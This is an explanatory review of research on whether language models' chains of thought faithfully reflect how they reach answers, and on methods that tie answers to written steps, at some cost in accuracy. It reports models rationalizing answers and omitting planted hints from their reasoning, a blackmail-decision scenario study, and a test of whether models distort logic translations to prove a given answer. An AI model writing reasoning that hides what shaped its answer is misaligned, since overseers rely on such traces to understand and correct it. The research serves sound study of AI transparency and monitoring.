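# Faithful reasoning and task accuracy in language models: what methods against rationalized answers cost

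## What faithfulness and accuracy mean here, and how each is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually answers multi-step questions better if it first writes out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Early models wrote one when prompted to think step by step. Developers trained later reasoning models to write one without that prompt.

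A language model's written steps can look like an explanation of its answer without showing how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out the third side, 13 cm, and adds up to 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may go through the same geometry, write 32 cm at the end, and never mention where the 32 came from. Barez, Wu and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the steps show how the model reached its answer.

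This is called rationalization, which means writing reasoning to support an answer already fixed by something else. The false line in the example is a deliberate trap, but models also rationalize without one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents the behavior in leading models on naturally worded questions. Several research groups have tried to prevent it by making the answer depend on the written steps, and their reports differ on whether this raises or lowers the share of correct answers.

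### Faithfulness, reliance and disclosure

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the definition of faithfulness that later work on chains of thought adopted: an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. A program that has learned to imitate human explanations can produce very plausible explanations that may not be faithful.

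Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not grade faithfulness by reading the explanation, because a reader who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also argue that the grade should not depend on the correct answer, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. They oppose a yes-or-no verdict because any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the process. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and tasks.

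Experiments on chains of thought have mostly measured two parts of faithfulness, reliance and disclosure. Reliance is how much the answer causally depends on the written steps, and researchers test it by altering the steps. Disclosure is whether the written steps mention an influence that changed the answer. Researchers usually test it by planting such an influence in the prompt and checking whether the steps mention it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, sort the existing tests of whole chains in much the same way.

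Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that a chain of thought can drive the answer and still omit what shaped the chain. Even a chain that drives the answer and states what shaped it would fall short of the full definition from Barez and colleagues, which requires the text to include every critical cause of the answer. No test so far checks for causes that the experimenter did not think of.

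### Cutting the reasoning short

The most common test of reliance comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Working at the AI company Anthropic, they used a dialogue model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and eight multiple-choice tests. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each chain after every sentence in turn, starting with no sentences, and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all four, the other three probably did not decide it.

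The result is a curve. Let m(t) be the share of chains for which the model, given only the first fraction t of the sentences, picks the same answer as with the whole chain. The score is the area over this curve:

area over the curve = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(t)) dt

Suppose the model matches its final answer 60% of the time with none of its reasoning steps, 80% with half of them and 100% with all of them. The gaps from 100% are 40, 20 and 0 points. Plotting these gaps against the fraction of steps included and joining them with straight lines gives an area under the lines of 0.20. A score of 0 means the steps never changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues compute the area separately for chains of each length and average the results, giving more weight to common lengths.

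| Test | Area over the curve, truncation | Area over the curve, inserted mistake | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 | +1.02 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 | +3.77 |
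| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 | +2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 | +2.28 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 | +0.77 |

*Results of Lanham and colleagues for the 175-billion-parameter model.*

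How much a model relies on its reasoning steps is a different quantity from how much it benefits from them. On AQuA (top row), the model relies on its steps and gains 15 points from them, while on ARC Easy (bottom row) it does neither. LogiQA has the second-highest reliance score, 0.26, but a gain of only one point. The steps there often change the answer, but they must make nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, since accuracy barely changes. On HellaSwag, the model relies on its steps about as much as on MMLU, and they make it less accurate. A method can therefore raise reliance without making the steps useful.

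A high truncation score shows that the answer was still open until late in the text, but not that the text describes how the model settled it. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that raw counts of changed answers greatly overstate dependence on reasoning, because disrupting the format changes behavior by itself. It still found a real but modest effect when comparing shortened reasoning with neutral filler text.

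*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested a measure similar to the truncation score against human labels of faithfulness. The measure removes one step at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes. In pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful chain, it scored the faithful chain higher only about 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Among chains with correct answers, faithful ones averaged 0.23 and rationalizations 0.41. The paper suggests that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has written a rationalization around one answer cannot. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, human labels are poor evidence of faithfulness. But the reversal also appeared on chains that the experimenters had labeled by adding and removing a hint, so the annotators'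 judgment cannot fully explain it.

A low score doesn't prove rationalization either. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model settled on a conclusion could still be an accurate account of how it got there. The model may be able to solve the problem without writing out any reasoning, as it can for 96% of ARC Easy.

Two variants of the measure recur in later work. The same-answer rate, which uses only the starting point of the curve, is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues used it to compare models of different sizes. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses the other variant, which records at each cut whether the answer is correct. The original measure records whether the answer matches the model's own final answer,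 so scores with the same name are not always on the same scale.

### Inserting a mistake

The second test corrupts the chain rather than only truncating it. Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence to include an error, deleted everything after that sentence, let the original model continue from there, and then asked it for the final answer.

One of their AQuA questions says that 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The experimenters changed the 24% to 20%. The model continued from the false figure and got 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%. The area over the curve is calculated as before, but with the position of the mistake instead of the position of the cut. The eight tests rank in almost the same order on both measures.

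A high score is fairly direct evidence that the text influences what the model writes after it. It does not show that the model would have needed the text if nobody had tampered with it, or that the text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

The low scores are harder to interpret. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, and classified how it continued after the mistake. The model either followed the error to a wrong answer, silently bypassed it and carried on with the correct reasoning, or pointed it out and repaired it. On grade-school math, 94.5% of continuations silently bypassed the mistake and 3.9% followed it. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, 37.4% silently bypassed it, 21.7% corrected it openly and 40.9% followed it.

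Open correction and silent bypass both leave the answer unchanged, so both lower the score. But a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3" has clearly read its own steps. Training that makes a model better at catching its own errors should raise its accuracy and lower its score on this test, and someone looking only at the two numbers would see a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. The split between open correction and silent bypass is uncertain. Silent bypass made up anywhere from 4% to 89% of the cases in which the error did not spread, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the language model that sorted them. Two human annotators agreed completely on which errors did spread.

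Resck and colleagues infer that models rely on their reasoning steps when they cannot recall the answer, which would explain why they sometimes ignore mistakes in those steps. They put the same factual questions to four small models in eight languages and replaced one word in each chain of reasoning with its opposite. The swap changed the probability of the answer for 4% of questions in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text to learn from. The Yoruba figures come from the 35% of attempts that produced a usable chain and answer, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the explanation also fits the ARC Easy row of the table.

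An inserted mistake may also have little effect because the model didn't write it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone. Inserting sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other reasoning chains barely changed the decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point changed it much more. An inserted mistake is nearly always text that the model would not have produced, so the test can understate how much the model relies on its own words.

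### Suggesting a wrong answer

The usual test of disclosure changes the question and leaves the reasoning steps alone. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) added a suggestion to each question, in which the user says that a wrong option seems correct, "but I'm curious to hear what you think". They then compared the model's accuracy with and without the suggestion. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points when the model wrote a chain of thought and by 16.6 points when it saw worked examples and answered directly, so writing out steps gave no protection. The researchers never saw a chain of thought that mentioned the suggestion.

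The size of this drop mixes two things, how easily the suggestion sways the model and whether the model admits it. A small drop shows that the model resisted this suggestion, and leaves open what it would have written had it given in. *Lie to Me* (2026) keeps the two apart. Its influence rate is the share of runs in which the hint moved the answer to the hinted option. Its disclosure rate covers only the answers that the hint influenced:

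disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Barez and colleagues cite rates of about 25% for the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A high rate would show only that a model reports one known influence, not that the remaining steps affected the answer or that the model reports influences nobody planted.

What a low rate shows is in dispute. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that silence about a hint often means an incomplete account and not a false one. Their main evidence is a swap. They took chains that a model had written after reading a hint but that never mentioned it, and gave them to the model together with the original question, without the hint. If x is the plain question, c the chain the model writes for it, and c′ the chain it writes when the hint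 is present, then

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. This is the part of the hint's influence that passes through the written steps. With a hint of the form "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", it was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Macar and colleagues found the same with another model, and could watch the pull build up gradually over the chain. These models were relying on their steps while failing to disclose what had bent them.

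Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question. For one model, the chance that at least one chain in 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. That figure is unreliable because the language model used to detect mentions was right only 36% of the time when it reported one. The small models almost never mentioned hints hidden in formatting or metadata, however many chains were sampled. The evidence that chains are merely incomplete is therefore much stronger for some hints than for others, and someone with only one chain to read may still not see the hint mentioned.

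None of the three tests measures the model's internal process directly. Lanham and colleagues call this a key limitation of their work because, without an independent record of how the model reached its answer, nobody can verify the tests' results or say how much weight to give each test when they disagree.

### Accuracy and its cost

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer matches the answer key. A method's accuracy loss is a stated baseline's accuracy minus the method's, in percentage points, so a negative loss is a gain. Compared with answering without steps, a chain of thought has a loss of −15.3 points on AQuA and +4.7 points on HellaSwag.

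Whether a method appears to lower or raise accuracy can depend on the baseline. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested factored decomposition, which breaks a question into subquestions and answers each in a fresh context without the original question. Averaged over four tests, its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary chain of thought, 79.7% for direct answering after worked examples, and 72.8% for direct answering without examples. The method therefore loses 4.2 points against the first baseline but gains 2.1 and 9.0 points against the other two. For someone who already uses a chain of thought and wants steps they can rely on to some extent, the 4.2-point loss is the relevant figure. With 1,200 questions, chance alone can shift each average by about a point, so the 4.2-point loss is fairly secure and the 2.1-point gain less so.

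Measures of faithfulness and accuracy may not be independent. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found that the same-answer rate, once corrected for models' bias toward certain answer letters, rises closely with accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a different measure and found only weak or inconsistent links between unfaithfulness and correctness. Whether faithfulness and accuracy appear to conflict depends partly on which test a study used.

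There is still reason to expect methods against rationalization to lower accuracy somewhat, because they have to block routes to the answer that bypass the written steps, and some of those routes lead to correct answers. These methods fall into four families. Modular inference splits the reasoning into separate model calls, each of which sees only part of the problem. In solver execution, the model writes a program or logical formulas, and a deterministic program computes the answer from them. In question decomposition, the model answers a series of subquestions, either in fresh contexts or in one continuous text (chain-of-thought decomposition). The fourth family trains the model, rewarding it when its steps influence its answer or meet some other test of faithfulness.

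## 2022: separate modules for choosing facts and drawing inferences

In May 2022, three researchers at the AI company DeepMind published a form of modular inference for logic puzzles. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, split each step of reasoning between two calls to a language model. The selection call reads the question and the context, a list of facts and rules, and picks out a few statements. The inference call reads only those statements and writes one conclusion. A program adds the conclusion to the context, and the loop starts again. If Cₜ is the context after t rounds and q is the question, then

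sₜ = select(Cₜ, q)

fₜ = infer(sₜ)

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}

After a fixed number of rounds, the last conclusion gives the answer. The question q appears only in the first line.

In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether the statement "Harry is not quiet" is true. The context says that Harry is young, that young people are nice, that anyone nice is round and that anyone round is quiet, along with several irrelevant statements. In the first step, the selection call picks "Harry is young" and the rule about young people, and the inference call writes that Harry is nice. The second step infers that he is round and the third that he is quiet, so the statement is false.

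A model writing an ordinary chain of thought could finish in one step by making up a rule that young people are quiet. The selection call can't, because it can only pick statements already in the context. When Creswell and colleagues first let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts. They then had it assign a probability to each statement in the context, and a program picked the most probable one.

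A model could also guess the answer from the wording of the question. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *LAMBADA* that statements containing "not" are mostly false in ProofWriter, the collection that Harry's puzzle comes from. Guessing "false" would therefore be right here without any reasoning. The inference call does not include the question, so the model cannot shape its conclusion to fit such a guess. The model also cannot write the three steps and then ignore them, because the system takes its answer from the conclusions.

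The selection call does see the question, so rationalization is still possible. In another puzzle, Bernhard and Brian are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and the question is what color Julius the rhino is. The system picked Greg and answered green. The trace shows that the answer was based on Greg, but not why the model picked him over the two white rhinos.

The inference call can also draw conclusions that its statements don't support. In one trace it received the rule that Erin is white if Erin is smart and rough, and the facts that Erin is green and rough. It concluded that Erin is white, although no statement it received said that Erin is smart. The conclusion happened to be true because of a different rule that the selection call had not picked.

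### The results of May 2022

Creswell and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family, with five worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Five of their ten tasks came from bAbI, a set of toy problems such as working out which room a football is in. The other five were ProofWriter puzzles that take up to five steps. They compared their system with the same model on its own and with one 40 times larger, each answering directly or with a chain of thought.

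| System | Exact match (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, direct answer | 2.94 | 57.31 |
| 7B model, chain of thought | 41.32 | – |
| 7B model, Selection-Inference | 58.75 | – |
| 280B model, direct answer | 31.19 | 51.45 |
| 280B model, chain of thought | 44.03 | – |

*Average accuracy on the ten tasks in Creswell and colleagues' experiment.*

The paper's summary reports a gain of more than 100% over the plain 7B model, but the size of the gain depends on the scoring. Exact match accepts an answer only if its text matches the answer key, apart from capitals and punctuation, and this requirement probably caused most of the plain model's failures. When the experimenters had the plain model choose among listed options instead, it came within 1.4 points of Selection-Inference. Neither comparison is quite fair, because exact match can reject a correct answer for its wording,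 while multiple choice is easier since a guess can be right.

Selection-Inference's 17-point lead over chain of thought seems to come from ProofWriter, where it averaged 57.9% and chain of thought with the same model averaged 15.7%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, since every statement was either true or false, so many of the chains must have ended without a usable answer. Selection-Inference always gave a usable answer, because a program marked a statement true if one of the conclusions matched it and false otherwise. A system that proved nothing would still have been right about every false statement. If the ten tasks count equally, the ProofWriter gap is big enough to explain the whole lead, and chain of thought probably did about as well or better on bAbI.

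The experimenters also set the number of rounds by hand to match the number of steps each ProofWriter puzzle needed, but gave chain of thought no such help.

Still, splitting up the steps probably helped, because language models of the time could usually manage a single inference but did badly when they had to link several. Even the 280B model averaged only 13.6% above chance on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. Selection-Inference turns one long problem into a series of short ones. When Creswell and colleagues fine-tuned the two modules (trained them further) on ProofWriter proofs, the inference module soon got more than 99% of single steps right, and the whole system reached 78.95% accuracy. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong statements.

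### A rule for stopping and a search over traces

In August 2022, two of the three researchers, Creswell and Shanahan, published a fuller system in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. They call reasoning faithful if it mirrors a logically valid proof. Every statement used in a step must come from the context or from an earlier conclusion, and every conclusion must follow from the statements selected for it. A model that accurately reported its own bad logic would be unfaithful by this definition, though it would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's.

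The new selection module is a fine-tuned model that refers to sentences only by number, as in "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1". A program then replaces the numbers with the sentences, so the module cannot pass on an invented fact.

Another fine-tuned model, the halter, determines when to stop. After each round, it takes the question and the latest conclusion and outputs yes or no for whether the question can now be answered. If the output is yes, a second prompt gives the halter the conclusion and the answer options, without the question, and the halter picks the option that best matches the conclusion. On ProofWriter, a single prompt handles both steps. If the halter doesn't output yes within a set number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown".

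The last addition is a search over reasoning traces. The selection module can pick different statements from the same context, so the system tries several next steps, keeps the most promising partial traces and extends each again. A fourth model scores the steps. Creswell and Shanahan trained it on real proofs and on copies with one supporting statement replaced by a random one.

They tested the system on ProofWriter and on school science questions adapted from EntailmentBank. The easier version of the science task includes only the facts needed for the answer, while the harder version adds irrelevant ones. Every module was a 7-billion-parameter model. One main baseline was a model trained to write a proof and then an answer in one pass. The other was a model trained to write only the proof, which then went to the same halter the system used.

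| System | ProofWriter (%) | Science, needed facts only (%) | Science, with irrelevant facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer in one pass | 65.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |
| Proof in one pass, halter | 79.9 | 78.5 | 60.3 |
| Selection-Inference, halter | 78.3 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Proof in one pass, halter, search | 85.4 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Selection-Inference, halter, search | 88.1 | 83.2 | 72.9 |

*Accuracy of the fine-tuned systems in Creswell and Shanahan's experiments.*

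The full system was more accurate than the model that wrote a proof and an answer, by 22.7 points on ProofWriter and by more than 65 on the harder science task. Most of this gain came from the halter and the search, which also work with ordinary proofs. With the halter but no search, separating selection from inference lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on ProofWriter and by 6.1 and 4.4 points on the two science tasks. When both systems used search, the separated one was 2.7 points ahead on ProofWriter, level on the easier science task and 3.3 points behind on the harder one. So restricting what each module sees lowered accuracy slightly, and search made up the loss on two of the three tasks.

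The restriction clearly reduced the number of invented facts. On the harder science task, the one-pass proofs with halter and search contained invented facts in 40% of problems, while the separated system's proofs contained none.

The May paper argued that the answers depended on the steps because the design gave the system no other way to reach an answer. Creswell and Shanahan tested part of this claim by giving the systems a context from a different science question. The separated system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%, while the model that wrote the proof and answer together still got 30.0%, presumably from what it had learned in training. The test shows that the separated system relied on the supplied facts, but it did not alter the written steps, which Lanham and colleagues did later.

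A second test removed the facts from ProofWriter puzzles and left only the rules, which should have made them impossible to solve. The separated system answered "Unknown" 69.7% of the time, as it should. But it got nearly all of the remaining puzzles right, where guessing would have got about half, giving it an overall accuracy of 29.5%. The selection module, which sees the question, may have picked a rule ending in the right conclusion, and the inference module may then have applied it without the missing fact, much as in the case of Erin. If so, the design reduced the use of this shortcut but did not eliminate it.

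### Later tests with stronger models

Later researchers got worse results with Selection-Inference than the original paper reported. They used it mainly as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it.

Kazemi and colleagues, at Google, ran Selection-Inference on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. On the deepest problems in PrOntoQA, another set of artificial logic puzzles, it scored about a third lower than chain of thought. Each conclusion is added to the context, so the selection call has more statements to choose from each round, and later rounds were less likely to produce a useful step. The system also repeated conclusions. It drew five different conclusions in five rounds on only 29% of the hard ProofWriter puzzles that it wrongly gave up on.

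In that study, chain of thought reached some of its correct answers without valid reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 of its correct answers to five-step ProofWriter puzzles and found a correct proof for only 28%. Many of the others used an invented fact or rule that led to the right answer. They argue that Selection-Inference cannot use such shortcuts, which would explain part of its lower score.

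*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) offers a check on that explanation because it counted an answer as correct only if every step in its proof was valid, which removes credit for shortcuts. He and Roy checked the proofs by hand for 1,790 problems from five collections. Selection-Inference scored 55.8% against 51.2% for chain of thought with GPT-4o-mini, but 70.4% against 72.0% with GPT-4o and 70.6% against 73.6% with Llama 3.3 70B. It still trailed slightly with the two stronger models, so the loss of shortcuts cannot fully explain its lower accuracy. He and Roy attribute the shortfall to each round starting again from the whole list of statements instead of building on the last conclusion, which leads to failed and repeated steps.

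*DetermLR* (2023) reports better results for Selection-Inference, though it scored only the answers. With GPT-4, Selection-Inference beat chain of thought by 1.5 to 3.3 points on five logic tasks, but it needed 11 to 17 steps per problem. When chain of thought was given a similar budget, using a majority vote over 16 chains, the lead shrank to between 0.4 and 1.7 points. Four of the tasks had only 179 to 600 questions, so any single lead could be due to chance, but Selection-Inference led on all five.

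Hiding information from its modules does not seem to limit Selection-Inference, since He and Roy's own method hides more and reached 95.6% with GPT-4o. That is 23.6 points above chain of thought and 7.6 above OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. In their method, only the module that checks whether a conclusion settles the question sees the statement to be proved, although a simple program also uses the statement's wording to decide which rules to try first. The method builds each step on the last conclusion, keeps a shared store of everything it has proved and backtracks from dead ends. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that isolated contexts might help by keeping a model from learning shortcuts that fail on new kinds of problems.

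These studies tested Selection-Inference only on models from 2024 or earlier. There appears to be no published test of it on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether it would help or hurt current reasoning models.

### When the facts are not supplied

Every accuracy figure above for Selection-Inference comes from tasks that put the necessary facts in the prompt, except for Creswell and Shanahan's two tests with wrong or missing facts. *DetermLR* even narrowed LogiQA, the civil service exam questions, to 179 whose text states the premises. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that in most real settings nobody will supply the necessary facts. Without them, the selection module has nothing to choose from, and letting the model supply facts from memory would bring back the invented facts that the design was meant to exclude.

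Supplying raw documents may not be enough either. In the May 2022 paper, Gopher models answered two-step questions, such as when someone's father died. Without Selection-Inference, their accuracy averaged 13.6% from memory, 1.5% with Wikipedia passages in the prompt and 35.6% with only the relevant facts. Much of the difficulty was evidently in finding those facts, and most of that work was already done in the logic tasks.

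*Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (2026) proposes a modular system for this situation. A planning model writes abstract steps and a list of the facts it needs, outside tools look them up, and later stages extract the facts and combine them into an answer. Readers can check the source of the facts, but a wrong or missing search result can spoil the answer even if every inference is sound. Factored decomposition also isolates contexts, but it lets the model answer each subquestion from memory. This allows it to handle ordinary questions, though it may introduce false facts.

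## 2023: letting a program or logic solver compute the answer

Selection-Inference left every inference to a language model, which sometimes drew conclusions that its statements didn't support. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave that job to ordinary software. Their method, Faithful CoT, has two stages. A language model translates the question q into a program P, and a deterministic solver runs the program to get the answer a:

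P = translate(q)

a = solve(P)

The question is missing from the second line, so it can affect the answer only through the program.

Suppose the question is how many cars are in a parking lot after 2 cars join the 3 already there. The model breaks this into subquestions and, for each one, notes what the answer depends on and writes a line of Python.

| Subquestion | Basis | Python |
|---|---|---|
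| 1. How many cars are there at the start? | The text: "there are 3 cars" | start = 3 |
| 2. How many cars arrive? | The text: "2 more cars arrive" | arriving = 2 |
| 3. How many cars are in the lot? | Subquestions 1 and 2 | total = start + arriving |

*The translation of the parking-lot problem, with simplified variable names.*

In the second stage, a Python interpreter runs the right-hand column and returns 5. It ignores the other two columns, which are comments. The model never writes 5. If the model had written "start = 4", the system would have answered 6, even though the model could surely have given the right answer directly.

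### Where the gains came from

Lyu and colleagues tested the method with Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on ten benchmarks. It beat an ordinary chain of thought on nine.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought (%) | Faithful CoT (%) | Difference (points) | Difference with majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 63.3 | 72.3 | +9.0 | +2.0 |
| SVAMP (math) | 77.3 | 83.4 | +6.1 | +2.0 |
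| MultiArith (math) | 96.5 | 98.8 | +2.3 | −0.8 |
| ASDiv (math) | 80.0 | 80.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 42.1 | 47.2 | +5.1 | +9.4 |
| SayCan (plans for a kitchen robot) | 86.4 | 89.3 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5 | 63.0 | −9.5 | −14.6 |
| Date Understanding | 59.9 | 81.6 | +21.7 | +21.7 |
| Sports Understanding | 98.6 | 99.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 | +26.2 |

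*Results of Lyu and colleagues with Codex. The last column compares majority votes over 40 attempts per question.*

The paper's summary gives relative gains of 6.3% on math word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on multi-hop questions (which combine several facts) and 21.4% on relational inference. In percentage points, the gains are 4.5, 2.9, 4.2 and 10.4, respectively. The multi-hop figure averages a large gain on dates, almost no change on sports and a large loss on StrategyQA. The planning gain is also fragile, since the score ranged from 85.4% to 91.3% depending on the worked examples in the prompt.

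On StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, Faithful CoT did slightly worse than the same model answering directly, which scored 63.9%. Lyu and colleagues looked at the questions that only ordinary chain of thought got right. In 29% of them, the model had made syntax errors in Datalog, a logic language that was probably rare in its training data. Other failures came from irrelevant subquestions, wrong facts and bad reasoning from the facts. They add that many of these questions are hard because they require knowledge that a solver can't supply. Using a stronger model, GPT-4, didn't close the gap. Faithful CoT then scored only 54.0%, according to DebugML, a site where the researchers presented the method, while random guessing would score about half.

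When the model wrote the program and then predicted the result itself instead of running the solver, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on dates and 19.4 on family relationships. It rose by 2.9 on robot plans, where the answer is a list of actions that nearly repeats the steps. The drop on GSM8K left the model at 21.5%, barely above the 19.6% it got by answering directly, whereas an ordinary chain of thought reached 63.3%. An ordinary chain works out each intermediate number as it goes, but a program like the one above leaves "total" uncomputed. The solver is therefore essential to this format, but its advantage over ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K is only 9 points.

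Lyu and colleagues describe their results as a strong synergy between faithfulness and accuracy. A simpler explanation is that Codex was bad at arithmetic and calendar calculations, and the method had a program do them instead. They note that two other groups had models write Python programs at about the same time, purely to raise accuracy. On CLUTRR, the solver also came with a ready-made table of family rules, such as that a daughter's son is a grandson. The method does show that making the answer depend on the written steps need not lower accuracy, at least when a program can do the remaining work better than the model.

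### Logic-LM and formulas that would not run

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, May 2023) extended the approach to logic puzzles. For a puzzle about the order of five books on a shelf, a language model first represents each book's position as a number from 1 to 5 and writes the clue that the blue book is to the right of the yellow one as "blue_book > yellow_book". A solver then searches for positions that satisfy all the clues. Finally, an interpreter matches the result to one of the answer options, using fixed rules in simple cases and a language model in harder ones. When a language model does the matching, this is again a step where it could depart from what the solver found.

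The system used four solvers, one for each type of problem. If a syntax error kept the formulas from running, the system fell back on an ordinary chain of thought.

| Test | Chain of thought (%) | Logic-LM (%) | Difference (points) | Formulas that ran (%) | Accuracy when they ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.79 | 83.20 | −15.59 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 68.11 | 79.66 | +11.55 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
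| FOLIO (expert-written logic problems) | 70.58 | 78.92 | +8.34 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.25 | 87.63 | +12.38 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.06 | 43.04 | +7.98 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

*Results of Pan and colleagues with GPT-4, before any repair of faulty formulas.*

The average gain over chain of thought was 4.9 points with GPT-4 and 9.1 with the weaker GPT-3.5. (The paper's headline figure of 18.4% is the relative gain for GPT-3.5.)

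On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 solved nearly every puzzle when it reasoned in plain English, but its accuracy was almost 16 points lower when it used the solver. Every formula ran without syntax errors, so most of the wrong answers probably came from formulas that misstated the puzzle.

On the law school test, by contrast, only a third of the formulas ran. Logic-LM answered the other two-thirds of the questions by falling back on chain of thought, with no guarantee that the answers followed from the steps. If those answers matched the chain-of-thought baseline's, the whole 8-point gain came from the third of questions that the solver answered. Chain of thought would then have scored about 36% on those questions, against the solver's 60%.

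Pan and colleagues tried to fix formulas that failed to run by showing the model the solver's error message and asking for a corrected version. With GPT-4, this raised the share of FOLIO formulas that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among them fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can reveal a missing bracket, but not a valid formula with the wrong meaning, such as the one GPT-4 wrote when it confused "above" with "below" in an ordering puzzle.

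### Rationalization in the translation

When the solver supplies the answer, reliance is complete by design, because changing the program's result changes the answer. Disclosure is incomplete, because the program doesn't show why the model wrote it instead of a different one. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque.

One of the paper's examples shows how a model could still rationalize an answer. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model recalls a density for each and writes both as Datalog facts. The solver then compares them, and this comparison is certain to be correct. But a model that already favored "no" could write a density for the pear that gives "no", and its program would look the same as one written by a model with no answer in mind. A model swayed by a user's wrong suggestion could likewise write a density that supports the suggestion.

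The plain-language comments carry even less of a guarantee. Nothing in the main experiments forced them to agree with the code, and removing them hardly changed accuracy on three of the four benchmarks tested. Someone who can't read Python would have to rely on these comments, which are the only part of the chain that the solver doesn't run.

Crowd workers checked the chains that led to correct answers. They judged more than 90% fully correct for math, robot plans and sports, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. In one example, the model was asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. Its answer, yes, was correct and followed from its program, but the program relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

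*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 distort their translations to reach an answer, using 303 logic problems. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and then prove their answer. In one condition, the experimenters told the model which answer to prove, and ran each problem once for "true" and once for "false". This is close to a direct request for rationalization. If both proofs succeed, at least one translation is wrong, unless the problem contradicts itself.

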